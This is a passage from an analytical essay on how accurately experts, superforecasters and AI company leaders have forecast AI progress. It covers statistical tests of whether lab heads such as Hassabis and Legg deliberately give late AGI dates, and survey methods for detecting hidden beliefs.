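|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too early |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too late |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too late |
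| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too late |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | too early |

Some respondents saw higher starting figures because OpenAI's o3, announced around the time of the survey, raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72% and the best FrontierMath score to about 24%.

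These readers forecast benchmarks well and did not consistently predict too much or too little progress. Their largest error was underestimating revenue growth, which many expected to be double or triple but was almost fivefold. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but even tripling Epoch AI's estimate of the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

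Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of those ranges did, so they were, if anything, slightly too wide. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was bolder than its seven-point miss suggests. Epoch AI ran many models on the test, and 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them. The median respondent therefore expected a single model to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

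Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, were too low partly because some respondents lowered theirs, thinking AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. The companies were less reluctant to report them than these respondents had expected.

### Expert forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI in repeated rounds. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from November and December 2025. By then, AI progress had already exceeded most panelists' near-term benchmark forecasts.

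Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with later events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He says that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. The comparison is informal, and he chose the examples himself, though he includes forecasts he got wrong.

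Some of those misses are large. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year early. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the same date, again higher than most. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. More than six months after they did so, the panel's experts forecast lower scores for the end of 2026.

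The panel also forecast the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI could complete four times out of five. Most expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July.

The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, earlier than most forecasters expected, although Todd notes that mathematicians have yet to validate the proof, which could take years. He had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert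 AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

Knowing about these errors hasn't prevented new ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecaster's own predictions from mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could handle in 2026 already looked too conservative.

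The panel did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or economic growth by now, and so far they have been right.

### Outsiders who were too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development by 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it described. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about eighteen months.

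"AI 2027" predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

By August 2026 the project put the pace at 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The new estimate leaves out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the change in questions rather than faster progress.

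The writers were not building AGI themselves, so their forecast also shows that outsiders can be too early. But their scenario described what they considered the most likely course of events, not their median forecast. On the lopsided curve used earlier, the most likely time for AGI is about three and a half years away, but the forecaster gives a 73% chance that it will come later. Someone who honestly publishes his single most likely scenario should therefore expect to be too early more often than not.

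### What company leaders predicted

Todd offers a rule of thumb for company leaders: what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. That can be checked against the best-known predictions whose dates have passed:

| Who and when | What he predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | about half of the code Anthropic adopted, by an outside estimate |
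| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code within twelve months | over 80% at Anthropic after fourteen months, by its own count |
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | not achieved |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | disputed |
| Altman, October 2025 | an automated research intern by September 2026 | achieved on time, by OpenAI's own measurements |

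The last was a target and not a forecast, as Altman said at the time. None of the others came early.

Amodei's prediction has the best evidence, but the result still depends on what counts as code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes his prediction, which didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the most favourable case, his own company, and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its software. The figure was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts counted too, but few people would have understood Amodei to mean those.

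Amodei himself had said that the prediction was "absolutely true", then narrowed this to "many teams". Journalists reported the first version.

Executives' later claims were just as imprecise. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a figure of over 80% of merged code for May 2026, though the two figures may have counted different things. By the company's published figures, Amodei's 90% forecast was at least eight months late, which is within Todd's range or near its edge.

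Altman's prediction about agents is harder to judge. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. But Observer calls 2025 the year of AI agents, and describes enormous progress in programming alongside weak results in shopping and browsing. Someone judging by programming could reasonably call the prediction correct.

AI Forecast Ledger counts one of five settled predictions as a success, which makes AI forecasters look far too early. But its anonymous compilers say they log the loudest predictions, and predictions of late dates seldom get that much attention. If a company head had said in 2024 that AI would not write most of his company's code before 2028, he might have been badly wrong, but nobody would have put his prediction on a list of AI hype.

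The historical record has the same problem. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects only predictions whose dates have passed without the event, so it excludes any that were too late. It lists a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took thirty-nine years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. These men were building the technology, and their predictions were far too early.

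Even with that allowance, there is no sign here of leaders naming comfortable dates and then beating them.

### Honest reasons for being late

The simplest reason is that progress sped up and forecasters didn't know whether it would last. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In early 2025, a forecaster could reasonably expect either the new pace to continue or the old one to return. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between these two possibilities.

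A forecaster who assumes a pace halfway between the old and new ones will predict milestones too late if the faster pace continues. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the halfway pace is 1.45, or about 76% of the actual speed, so a milestone twelve months away looks almost sixteen months away. The forecaster has done nothing wrong, since the same assumption would have made the forecast too early if the old pace had returned.

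Forecasters also assume steady gains when progress follows a curve. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S shape, rising slowly from near zero, then steeply, then leveling off when only the hardest problems remain. Suppose a model scores 2%, then 5% six months later, then 13% six months after that. Someone who expects the last gain to repeat every six months will forecast 29% a year from now. If the scores follow a logistic S-curve, they will reach 53% by then.

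Todd admits to a version of this mistake, saying he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Near the top of a benchmark, a straight-line forecast overshoots because gains are shrinking. So someone who extrapolates every curve as a straight line will predict dates that are too late for new benchmarks and too early for old ones, even though their motives are the same in both cases.

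Another reason is reliance on base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on political questions, where things usually stay as they are. Expecting little change also worked well for most of the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Expecting little change works poorly for AI benchmarks, where scores have been changing quickly, and this probably explains some of the gap between superforecasters and experts.

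Forecasters can also get the overall mechanism right and the date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take and when that much would be available. Her forecast was centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her contested assumptions have held up, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so her error can't yet be measured. Cotra had no AI laboratory, so she had nothing to gain by stating a late date and then beating it.

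### Builders and outsiders

If these causes make everyone's forecasts too late, sandbagging should make the forecasts of people who build AI even later. Suppose a milestone is twelve months away and honest outsiders predict sixteen. A laboratory head who makes the same mistakes and deliberately adds three months will say nineteen.

The evidence leans against the claim that AI leaders give deliberately late dates. Leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early, while most outsiders underestimated progress. Leaders also expect more than outsiders in forecasts that haven't resolved. Murphy and colleagues say the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of what laboratory leaders warn of.

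This doesn't rule out padding, because leaders differ from outsiders in other ways. They see unreleased models, which should make their forecasts more accurate, and they have products to sell, which gives them a reason to give early dates. If hype moves a leader's stated date six months earlier and caution moves it three months later, the forecast will still look early, and nobody can separate the two effects using outcomes alone.

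The comparison is also uneven because the leaders and outsiders answered different questions. Amodei talked about code in an interview, while the LEAP panel forecast test scores on a form. Anthropic sells a programming tool, so a prediction about code advertises its product, which a date for AGI may not do. Amodei could therefore have been too early about code and still be giving a deliberately late date for AGI.

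A 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, described in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, put the same questions to 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy experts, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The industry and policy experts, as a combined group, expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did. The industry specialists also stood out for thinking that rapid progress could push economic growth above 4% a year. Klement attributes some of their optimism about growth to "talking your own book", or promoting one's own interests, which is the opposite of sandbagging. However, none of these forecasts has resolved, and people who work in the industry aren't necessarily the ones who would get credit for beating a date.

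Averages also can't rule out sandbagging by an individual. Hassabis's forecasts aren't among those scored here, and he could be an exception. But the comparison weakens the argument that a laboratory head must be sandbagging because AI keeps arriving sooner than people expect, since the people it surprised most had the least to gain from forecasting too late.

### From benchmarks to AGI

All of this evidence comes from shorter-term questions, and some critics think those questions make AI look more capable than it is. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On that measure, *AI 2027* and extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overestimated the length of research task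 that AI can complete. The gap between the forecasts and the data widened between June and October 2026.

If Naam is right, forecasters whose dates for test scores were too late may still have dates for AGI that are too early, because an AGI has to handle the messy work as well. The psychologist Gary Marcus goes further in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, saying that projections of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark". His criticism is fair for Musk's date, but most forecasters with short timelines named years that haven't come yet. It also doesn't explain why so many people underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics.

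The choice of questions may also make forecasters look later about AI than they are. People who write AI forecasting surveys tend to be interested in fast progress. Epoch AI says that AI Digest's questions help track the view that AI will soon automate AI research, and about half of them concerned benchmarks related to it. Researchers also design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores start low and have room to rise. Forecasts about robots or hospital paperwork might have been less late, or not late at all. This weakens the claim that forecasters are always late about AI more than it weakens the comparison with company leaders, whose predictions were mostly about programming, where AI has improved fastest.

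There is also little evidence that skill at near-term questions carries over to distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on resolved questions and views about risks to humanity by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. So a laboratory head who forecasts next year's scores perfectly may still give a sincere AGI date that is too early or too late.

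The 2022 tournament included one question about AGI itself, which will resolve by 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

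## What changes in a stated date can reveal

Nobody can score those two forecasts until 2030, but if the forecasters revise them before then, outsiders can study the revisions immediately. The test relies on the rule that an honest forecaster should not be able to predict which way, on average, his own forecast will move next. If he expects to be more confident in a year, he already has a reason to be more confident today.

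Suppose someone is about to toss two fair coins. He gives two heads a 25% chance. After the first toss, his estimate will be either 50% or 0%, which average to 25%. He knows his estimate will change, but he can't improve it by changing it in advance.

The same rule applies to AGI as long as the definition and the year stay fixed. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, the probabilities he might give next year, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, must average 20%.

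A sandbagger breaks this rule. If he says 20% but believes 40%, and plans to be candid in a year, he already expects to raise his stated figure then, to 40% on average.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned the rule into a test that outsiders can run. If forecasters use all their information, one revision should not help predict the next. He checked forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so a forecaster who had just revised upwards was likely to do so again.

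It is unlikely that all these forecasters were sandbagging. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions by major forecasters and concluded that the forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike large, rapid changes, perhaps because such changes look inconsistent. If such a forecaster learns something that should raise his estimate from 20% to 40%, he says 25%, then 30%, then 35%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests another honest cause. It found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who reacts too little to a breakthrough in AI will have to keep revising in the same direction.

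The test can also miss a real sandbagger. Suppose he always states half the probability he believes. His revisions will be half the size of honest ones but no easier to predict, until AGI arrives and he has to go to 100% at once. Before then, only someone who gradually moves his stated probability toward the one he believes will make predictable revisions.

### How far an honest forecaster should move

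Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster changes his mind with how much more certain he becomes. They measure the two like this:

movement = the sum of (each change in probability)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest when p is 50% and zero when the answer is known. For an honest forecaster who reasons correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

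In the coin example, the initial estimate is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops by 25 points and stays there, which gives a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises by 25 points and then rises or falls by another 50, which gives 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

A forecaster who starts at 20% for AGI by 2030 has an uncertainty of 0.16, so his movement should average 0.16 by the time the question resolves. If he goes from 20% to 80%, back to 20% and up to 80% again, he has already moved 1.08. An honest forecaster has less than a 15% chance of moving that much. If he instead climbs from 20% to 100% in eight equal steps, he moves only 0.08, half the expected amount.

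The steady climb in a single series can't establish that someone is gradually admitting the truth, even if it looks that way. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft illustrates this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory slightly more likely, so an honest observer's estimate keeps rising. The observer still can't profit from expecting this, because there is always a small chance that a gaffe will send the estimate to zero.

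For AGI, an honest forecaster's probability drifts the other way, falling a little each year that AGI doesn't arrive because less time remains before the end of 2030. The chance that AGI arrives and raises the probability to 100% offsets these falls on average, but anyone who looks only at the years before AGI will see just the falls. So we should expect someone's stated probability to decline slowly even if they have learned nothing. A slow rise needs an explanation, which could be a run of good news, a slow reaction to old news, or a late decision to be more candid.

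Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, so people with no date to beat also fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin also say in their draft that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one outcome, which is the pattern we would see if forecasters gradually became more candid.

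### From 20% to 80%

Suppose the head of an AI lab says there is a 20% chance of AGI by a certain year, and later raises that to 80%. It seems natural to suspect he was holding something back.

If an honest forecaster whose probabilities are sound gives 20% to each of 100 such questions, about 20 of the events will happen. His probability for each of those must reach at least 80% on its way to 100%, so at least 20 of the forecasts reach 80%. No more than 25 can, because about 80% or more of the forecasts that reach 80% must come true, and 80% of 25 is 20. His chance of going from 20% to at least 80% on any one question is therefore between 20% and 25%.

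The sandbagger says 20% but believes 40%, and his private belief is sound. By the same reasoning, the chance that his stated probability later reaches 80% is between 40% and 50%. This holds however he shades his later statements, as long as he never claims more than he believes.

One such rise is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, since it is between 1.6 (40 divided by 25) and 2.5 (50 divided by 20) times as likely from a sandbagger as from an honest forecaster. A critic who had put the chance that the man was sandbagging at 10% should raise it to between 15% and 22%. If the forecast never reaches 80%, the critic should become slightly less suspicious, since that happens to 75% to 80% of honest forecasters and 50% to 60% of sandbaggers.

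Even the factor of 1.6 to 2.5 only compares the sandbagger with an honest forecaster who was right to say 20%. Someone who sincerely believed 20% when the evidence supported 40% would reach 80% as often as the sandbagger does, so the rise can't help a critic choose between them. The superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030 is an extreme case, because sound forecasters who start at 1% reach 80% at most 1.25% of the time. If the superforecasters reach 80% before then, critics could reasonably conclude that the 1% was a bad forecast, but the rise wouldn't give them a reason to call it sandbagged.

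Pooling revisions across different events, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers, would help a little. If a laboratory head made the same climb on three independent milestones, the combined factor would be between about 4 and 16. But AI milestones are rarely independent, and pooling still can't distinguish a sandbagger from someone sincerely wrong about all three.

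### Why dates behave differently

Company heads mostly give dates instead of probabilities, and the rule doesn't hold for a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. He then sees about a 50% chance that it arrives within five years, so in 2025 he says 2030. If 2026 comes without AGI and he has learned nothing else, he still sees about a 50% chance within five years, so he says 2031, and after another year without AGI he says 2032.

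He could have predicted every one of these revisions, and he has been honest throughout. His series of dates leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives, because he would then stop giving dates.

How fast an honest date moves later depends on how the forecaster spreads probability across the years. The table compares this man with the invented forecaster from earlier, whose median is also five years but who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the first year or two. It shows each man's median, in years from his first forecast, if he learns only that AGI hasn't arrived.

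| Years that have passed without AGI | Constant 13% chance a year | The earlier forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The earlier forecaster barely changes his date at first, because he never expected AGI that soon. But neither man's date gets earlier, because time passing without AGI can only move an honest forecaster's median later. He would need new evidence to move it earlier.

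So a critic can't treat a later date as backtracking or an earlier one as a confession without knowing what the speaker learned in the meantime. Even then, revisions won't reveal a sandbagger who always adds three years to his real estimate, because his stated date will change at the same times and by the same amounts as an honest one.

### Always twenty years away

People often say that AGI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

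They also reported a cynical explanation. A date about twenty years away lets the predictor take credit for working on something important, with no risk of being proved wrong during his career. That would be dishonest if it were deliberate, but it isn't sandbagging, because a sandbagger wants a date that he can beat.

Armstrong and Sotala, who compiled the evidence, acknowledged a flaw in it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. They took it to record whether an expert had made a prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and several other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for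 futurists and 13% for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse".

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* had 65 predictions left after duplicates and other doubtful entries were removed. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until its date was only 0.13, so later predictors did not put AI noticeably closer than earlier ones had. This is only weak evidence of a receding date, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the date to recede. The typical prediction put AI about 30 years away, and the six from before 1980 all put it closer than that.

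Even if forecasters always said AGI was twenty years away, that would not prove dishonesty. Someone who believes there is a constant 3.4% chance of AGI each year will honestly say "twenty years" every year. But at that rate there is only a 12.5% chance of going sixty years without AGI, so a long wait should make them suspect that the true rate is lower and move their date back by more than a year each year. In any case, most people in the dataset were giving their first date, so it can't show whether individuals revised their dates honestly.

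Surveys of researchers don't fit the saying well either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the 2023 survey's median date for machines doing every task, 2047, was still roughly two decades away, and leaves open whether AI progress has broken the old habit of saying twenty years. But the median was 45 years away in the 2016 survey (2061) and 38 years away in the 2022 survey. If researchers habitually said twenty years, both medians should have been close to that.

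Whatever its cause, a date that keeps receding has so far been too early, which is the opposite of what a sandbagger wants.

### Metaculus and AI Futures

Recent dates, however, have mostly moved earlier. According to the same review, which discloses that language models drafted most of it, the crowd's median for AGI on Metaculus went from about 50 years away in 2020 (around 2070) to less than ten years away by 2025 (before 2035). In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032. Its questions set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

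The Metaculus crowd moved its AGI date 35 years earlier in the space of five years, though it had nothing to hide and was not expected to deliver AGI. If a laboratory head had made the same revision, people would surely have accused him of having hidden what he knew. A large revision is therefore not enough to show that the earlier date was deliberately late.

Whether a shift that large even suggests faulty reasoning depends on how unsure the crowd was in 2020, which the median doesn't show. If its timeline had the same shape as the earlier forecaster's, with a median of 50 years, it would have given AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2035. A sound forecast would rise from 2% to 50% less than 5% of the time. With twice the spread, the chance by 2035 would have been 16%, and a rise to 50% could happen almost a third of the time. For averages, Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series, however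 wild, could come from an honest forecaster unless we know how uncertain he was.

A crowd also isn't a single mind. People join and leave Metaculus, so its median can move even if nobody on it revises anything.

After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its writers' median forecasts moved later, towards 2030. The project has since raised its estimate of how closely events are tracking the scenario, which favours earlier dates.

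An honest forecaster who follows the evidence will sometimes reverse direction. AI 2027 was famous for the year in its title, and critics were waiting for its writers to abandon that date. Their reversal to a later date counts modestly in their favour because it exposed them to that criticism. But they work outside the AI labs, so the most that anyone could accuse them of is hype.

### Hassabis's dates

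Hassabis has given dates for longer than most company heads. The first is the twenty-year mission of 2010, though he recalled it only in 2025, when he knew how well it had held up. In March 2025, two months before Brin's joke, he told NBC News that AGI would probably arrive in "five to 10 years" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). He gave Kantrowitz the same range at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026.

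Four months later he told Axios that he expected AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029, which NDTV reported as three to four years away. About ten days after Google's conference, he said at Stanford that AGI was "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both the Davos and the Stanford remarks.

| When | What he said | Dates this implies | Definition reported with it |
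|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (recalled in 2025) | a mission of roughly twenty years | about 2030 | none |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | none |
| May 2025 | "just after" 2030, with most of the probability five to ten years away | mid-2030 to mid-2035 | everything the best human minds have done, with no obvious flaws |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | all human cognitive abilities, including those of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, plus physical skill |
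| May 2026, to Axios | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | none |
| Soon afterwards, at Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | none |

Marcus accuses Hassabis of holding two timelines at once. He agrees with the slower one and expects no AGI this decade.

The two ranges overlap by about a year, because five to ten years from January 2026 begins in January 2031 and "2030 plus or minus a year" runs to the end of 2031. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the middle of the first range is about three years later than the middle of the second, which is a large change in four months.

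News could explain the change in Hassabis's date. He told Axios that he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and that AI agents were "really happening now". He also described Anthropic's Mythos model, which had caught businesses and governments unprepared, as a good warning shot. A forecaster who learned a lot that spring should have moved his date earlier.

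The definition may also have changed. At Davos, Hassabis said that a full AGI would also need physical abilities like those of elite athletes, and that robotics was still a long way off. That is a harder standard than the one he gave in May 2025. Marcus quotes no definition from Stanford, so Hassabis's forecast there may have been for a machine that thinks like the best humans but lacks their physical abilities. If so, the two forecasts are compatible, though he should have told his audience that he had dropped a requirement.

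Alternatively, he may not have changed his mind. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) attributes to him both the five-to-ten-year range and a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If that is right, he put about half of his probability before the start of the range, and "around 2030" was his median in January as well as in May. The 50% figure is weak evidence because it is the newspaper's interpretation of a remark by Amodei, but it matches the even odds by 2030 that Marketing AI Institute reported from another interview.

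Hassabis said "five to ten years" in March 2025 and again ten months later, so the dates he implied slipped by ten months. One of Marcus's readers compared the phrase to nuclear fusion, which is always five to ten years away. Amodei's implied dates stayed about the same, because he said AI that beats humans at almost everything was "two to three years" away in Nolan's article of April 2025 and "one or two years" away at Davos. As the earlier table shows, an honest forecast can produce either pattern, and people who say "five to ten years" may not mean it to the month.

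None of this looks much like sandbagging. If Hassabis wanted to beat his date, he should have kept the January range, because AGI at the end of 2030 would have arrived just before the range began and several years before its middle. He publicly gave up most of that advantage in May, when he set a standard by which the same arrival would be on time.

A sandbagger who had come to expect AGI in 2027 might do the same, since 2030 would still be later than his real estimate. An earlier date also suited Hassabis's wish to make governments and economists hurry. The revision test could separate these explanations only if someone had recorded, many times, his probability for one definition of AGI by one fixed year. The public record contains six statements, two of them made within about two weeks of each other, and only two probabilities, both second-hand.

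### Legg's date

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly revised his date. Nolan reports that Legg has said "for decades" that his median forecast is 2028.

Waiting should have pushed his date later, even though keeping the same date sounds honest. Suppose he first gave it in 2005, and that his timeline had the same shape as the earlier forecaster's. If he had learned nothing else, twenty years without AGI would have moved his median to late 2036 by 2025. To keep saying 2028, he must have thought that progress in those years brought AGI more than eight years closer. It may well have, but the progress would have had to offset the waiting almost exactly, year after year. He would also have kept saying 2028 if he had simply grown attached to the date.

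Legg is still a useful comparison for Hassabis. He helped found the same company and presumably knows much of what Hassabis knows about its unreleased work. He would also share the credit if the company beat expectations, yet he gives a date about two years earlier. He may be using a lower standard for AGI, and Nolan doesn't say what standard Legg uses. In April 2025 Legg also co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper that called AGI by 2030 "plausible" and described the timing as highly uncertain, which is consistent with both men's dates. If the company had a policy of giving late dates, Legg was openly ignoring it.

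## Comparing public dates with private beliefs

If the head of an AI lab always adds three years to their real estimate, revisions to their public date won't reveal the added years. Detecting them would require finding out what the lab head privately believes. Survey researchers have methods for eliciting opinions that people would rather not state, and economists look at what people do with their money. Either approach might find a gap between someone's public date and another sign of their belief, but an honest person can show such a gap too.

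### With and without a name

The simplest test would be to ask a few hundred AI researchers when AGI will arrive, giving them all the same definition. Half, chosen at random, would answer publicly under their own names, and the rest would answer anonymously. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold much the same beliefs. If the named group typically said 12 years and the anonymous group said 10, answering publicly probably led people to give later dates.

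Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI timelines. AI Impacts' comparison of surveys with public statements comes closest, but the statements and survey answers came from different people.

The experiment would need many people because researchers disagree so much about when AGI will arrive. Suppose two-thirds of them give a waiting time between half and twice the typical one, which is probably less disagreement than real surveys find. The experimenter would then need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% delay. The test could therefore detect a delay across a profession, but not among the handful of people who run the leading laboratories.

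Even a clear gap wouldn't show that the named researchers had misstated their beliefs. Someone who knows his name will appear may look things up, apply the definition more strictly or give a date he is fairly sure of, while an anonymous respondent types the first number that comes to mind. Researchers who expect AGI very soon might also drop out on learning that their names would appear. The named group would then sound later even if everyone left in it was sincere. (The experimenter could check for this by comparing how many people dropped out of each group.)

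Anonymity may also fail to reveal a hidden belief, since some people avoid admitting an embarrassing opinion even to themselves. And a researcher who publicly gives a different date from the one he believes is probably protecting his reputation rather than planning to reach AGI before the stated date.

### Guessing what colleagues think

A survey can also look for hidden opinions by asking people what they think and what they expect their colleagues to say. If many people hold an opinion but few voice it, respondents will tend to underestimate how common it is.

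In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025, the participants gave the probability that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their group. Part of their pay depended on how accurate these guesses were.

| Group | People in the group | Average guess | Actual median |
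|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts guessed 18 points too low. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Caviola and Saad report such a test for four of the groups, so the probability that at least one would give a result this unlikely by chance is nearer 4%. The gap is probably real, though it is based on only 18 people.

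This gap is what we would expect if AI experts who think digital minds are coming soon tend to keep quiet about it, since their colleagues would then hear mostly from doubters and guess too low. Caviola and Saad suggest social or professional pressure as one possible explanation, but also that the survey may have attracted people with short timelines. Suppose the typical AI expert would say 32%, while those willing to answer a long survey about digital minds say 50%. The guesses would then be right about the profession, and the gap would come from who took part, not from experts hiding their views.

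Participants may also have believed that they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that other people are generally too conservative. The seven professional forecasters erred by 15 points in the other direction. Few people would conclude that forecasters are afraid to admit to long timelines, and with such a small group the gap may be due to chance.

Another limitation is that the question was about digital minds, not AGI. 89% of the participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so someone who expects digital minds by 2040 probably expects AGI by then too. But an AI expert might talk freely about AGI in 2032 and still not want colleagues to know that he expects machines to have feelings.

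### Paying for honest answers

People have little reason to reveal an awkward opinion if their answer has no consequences. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way of paying people for honesty even when nobody can check what they say.

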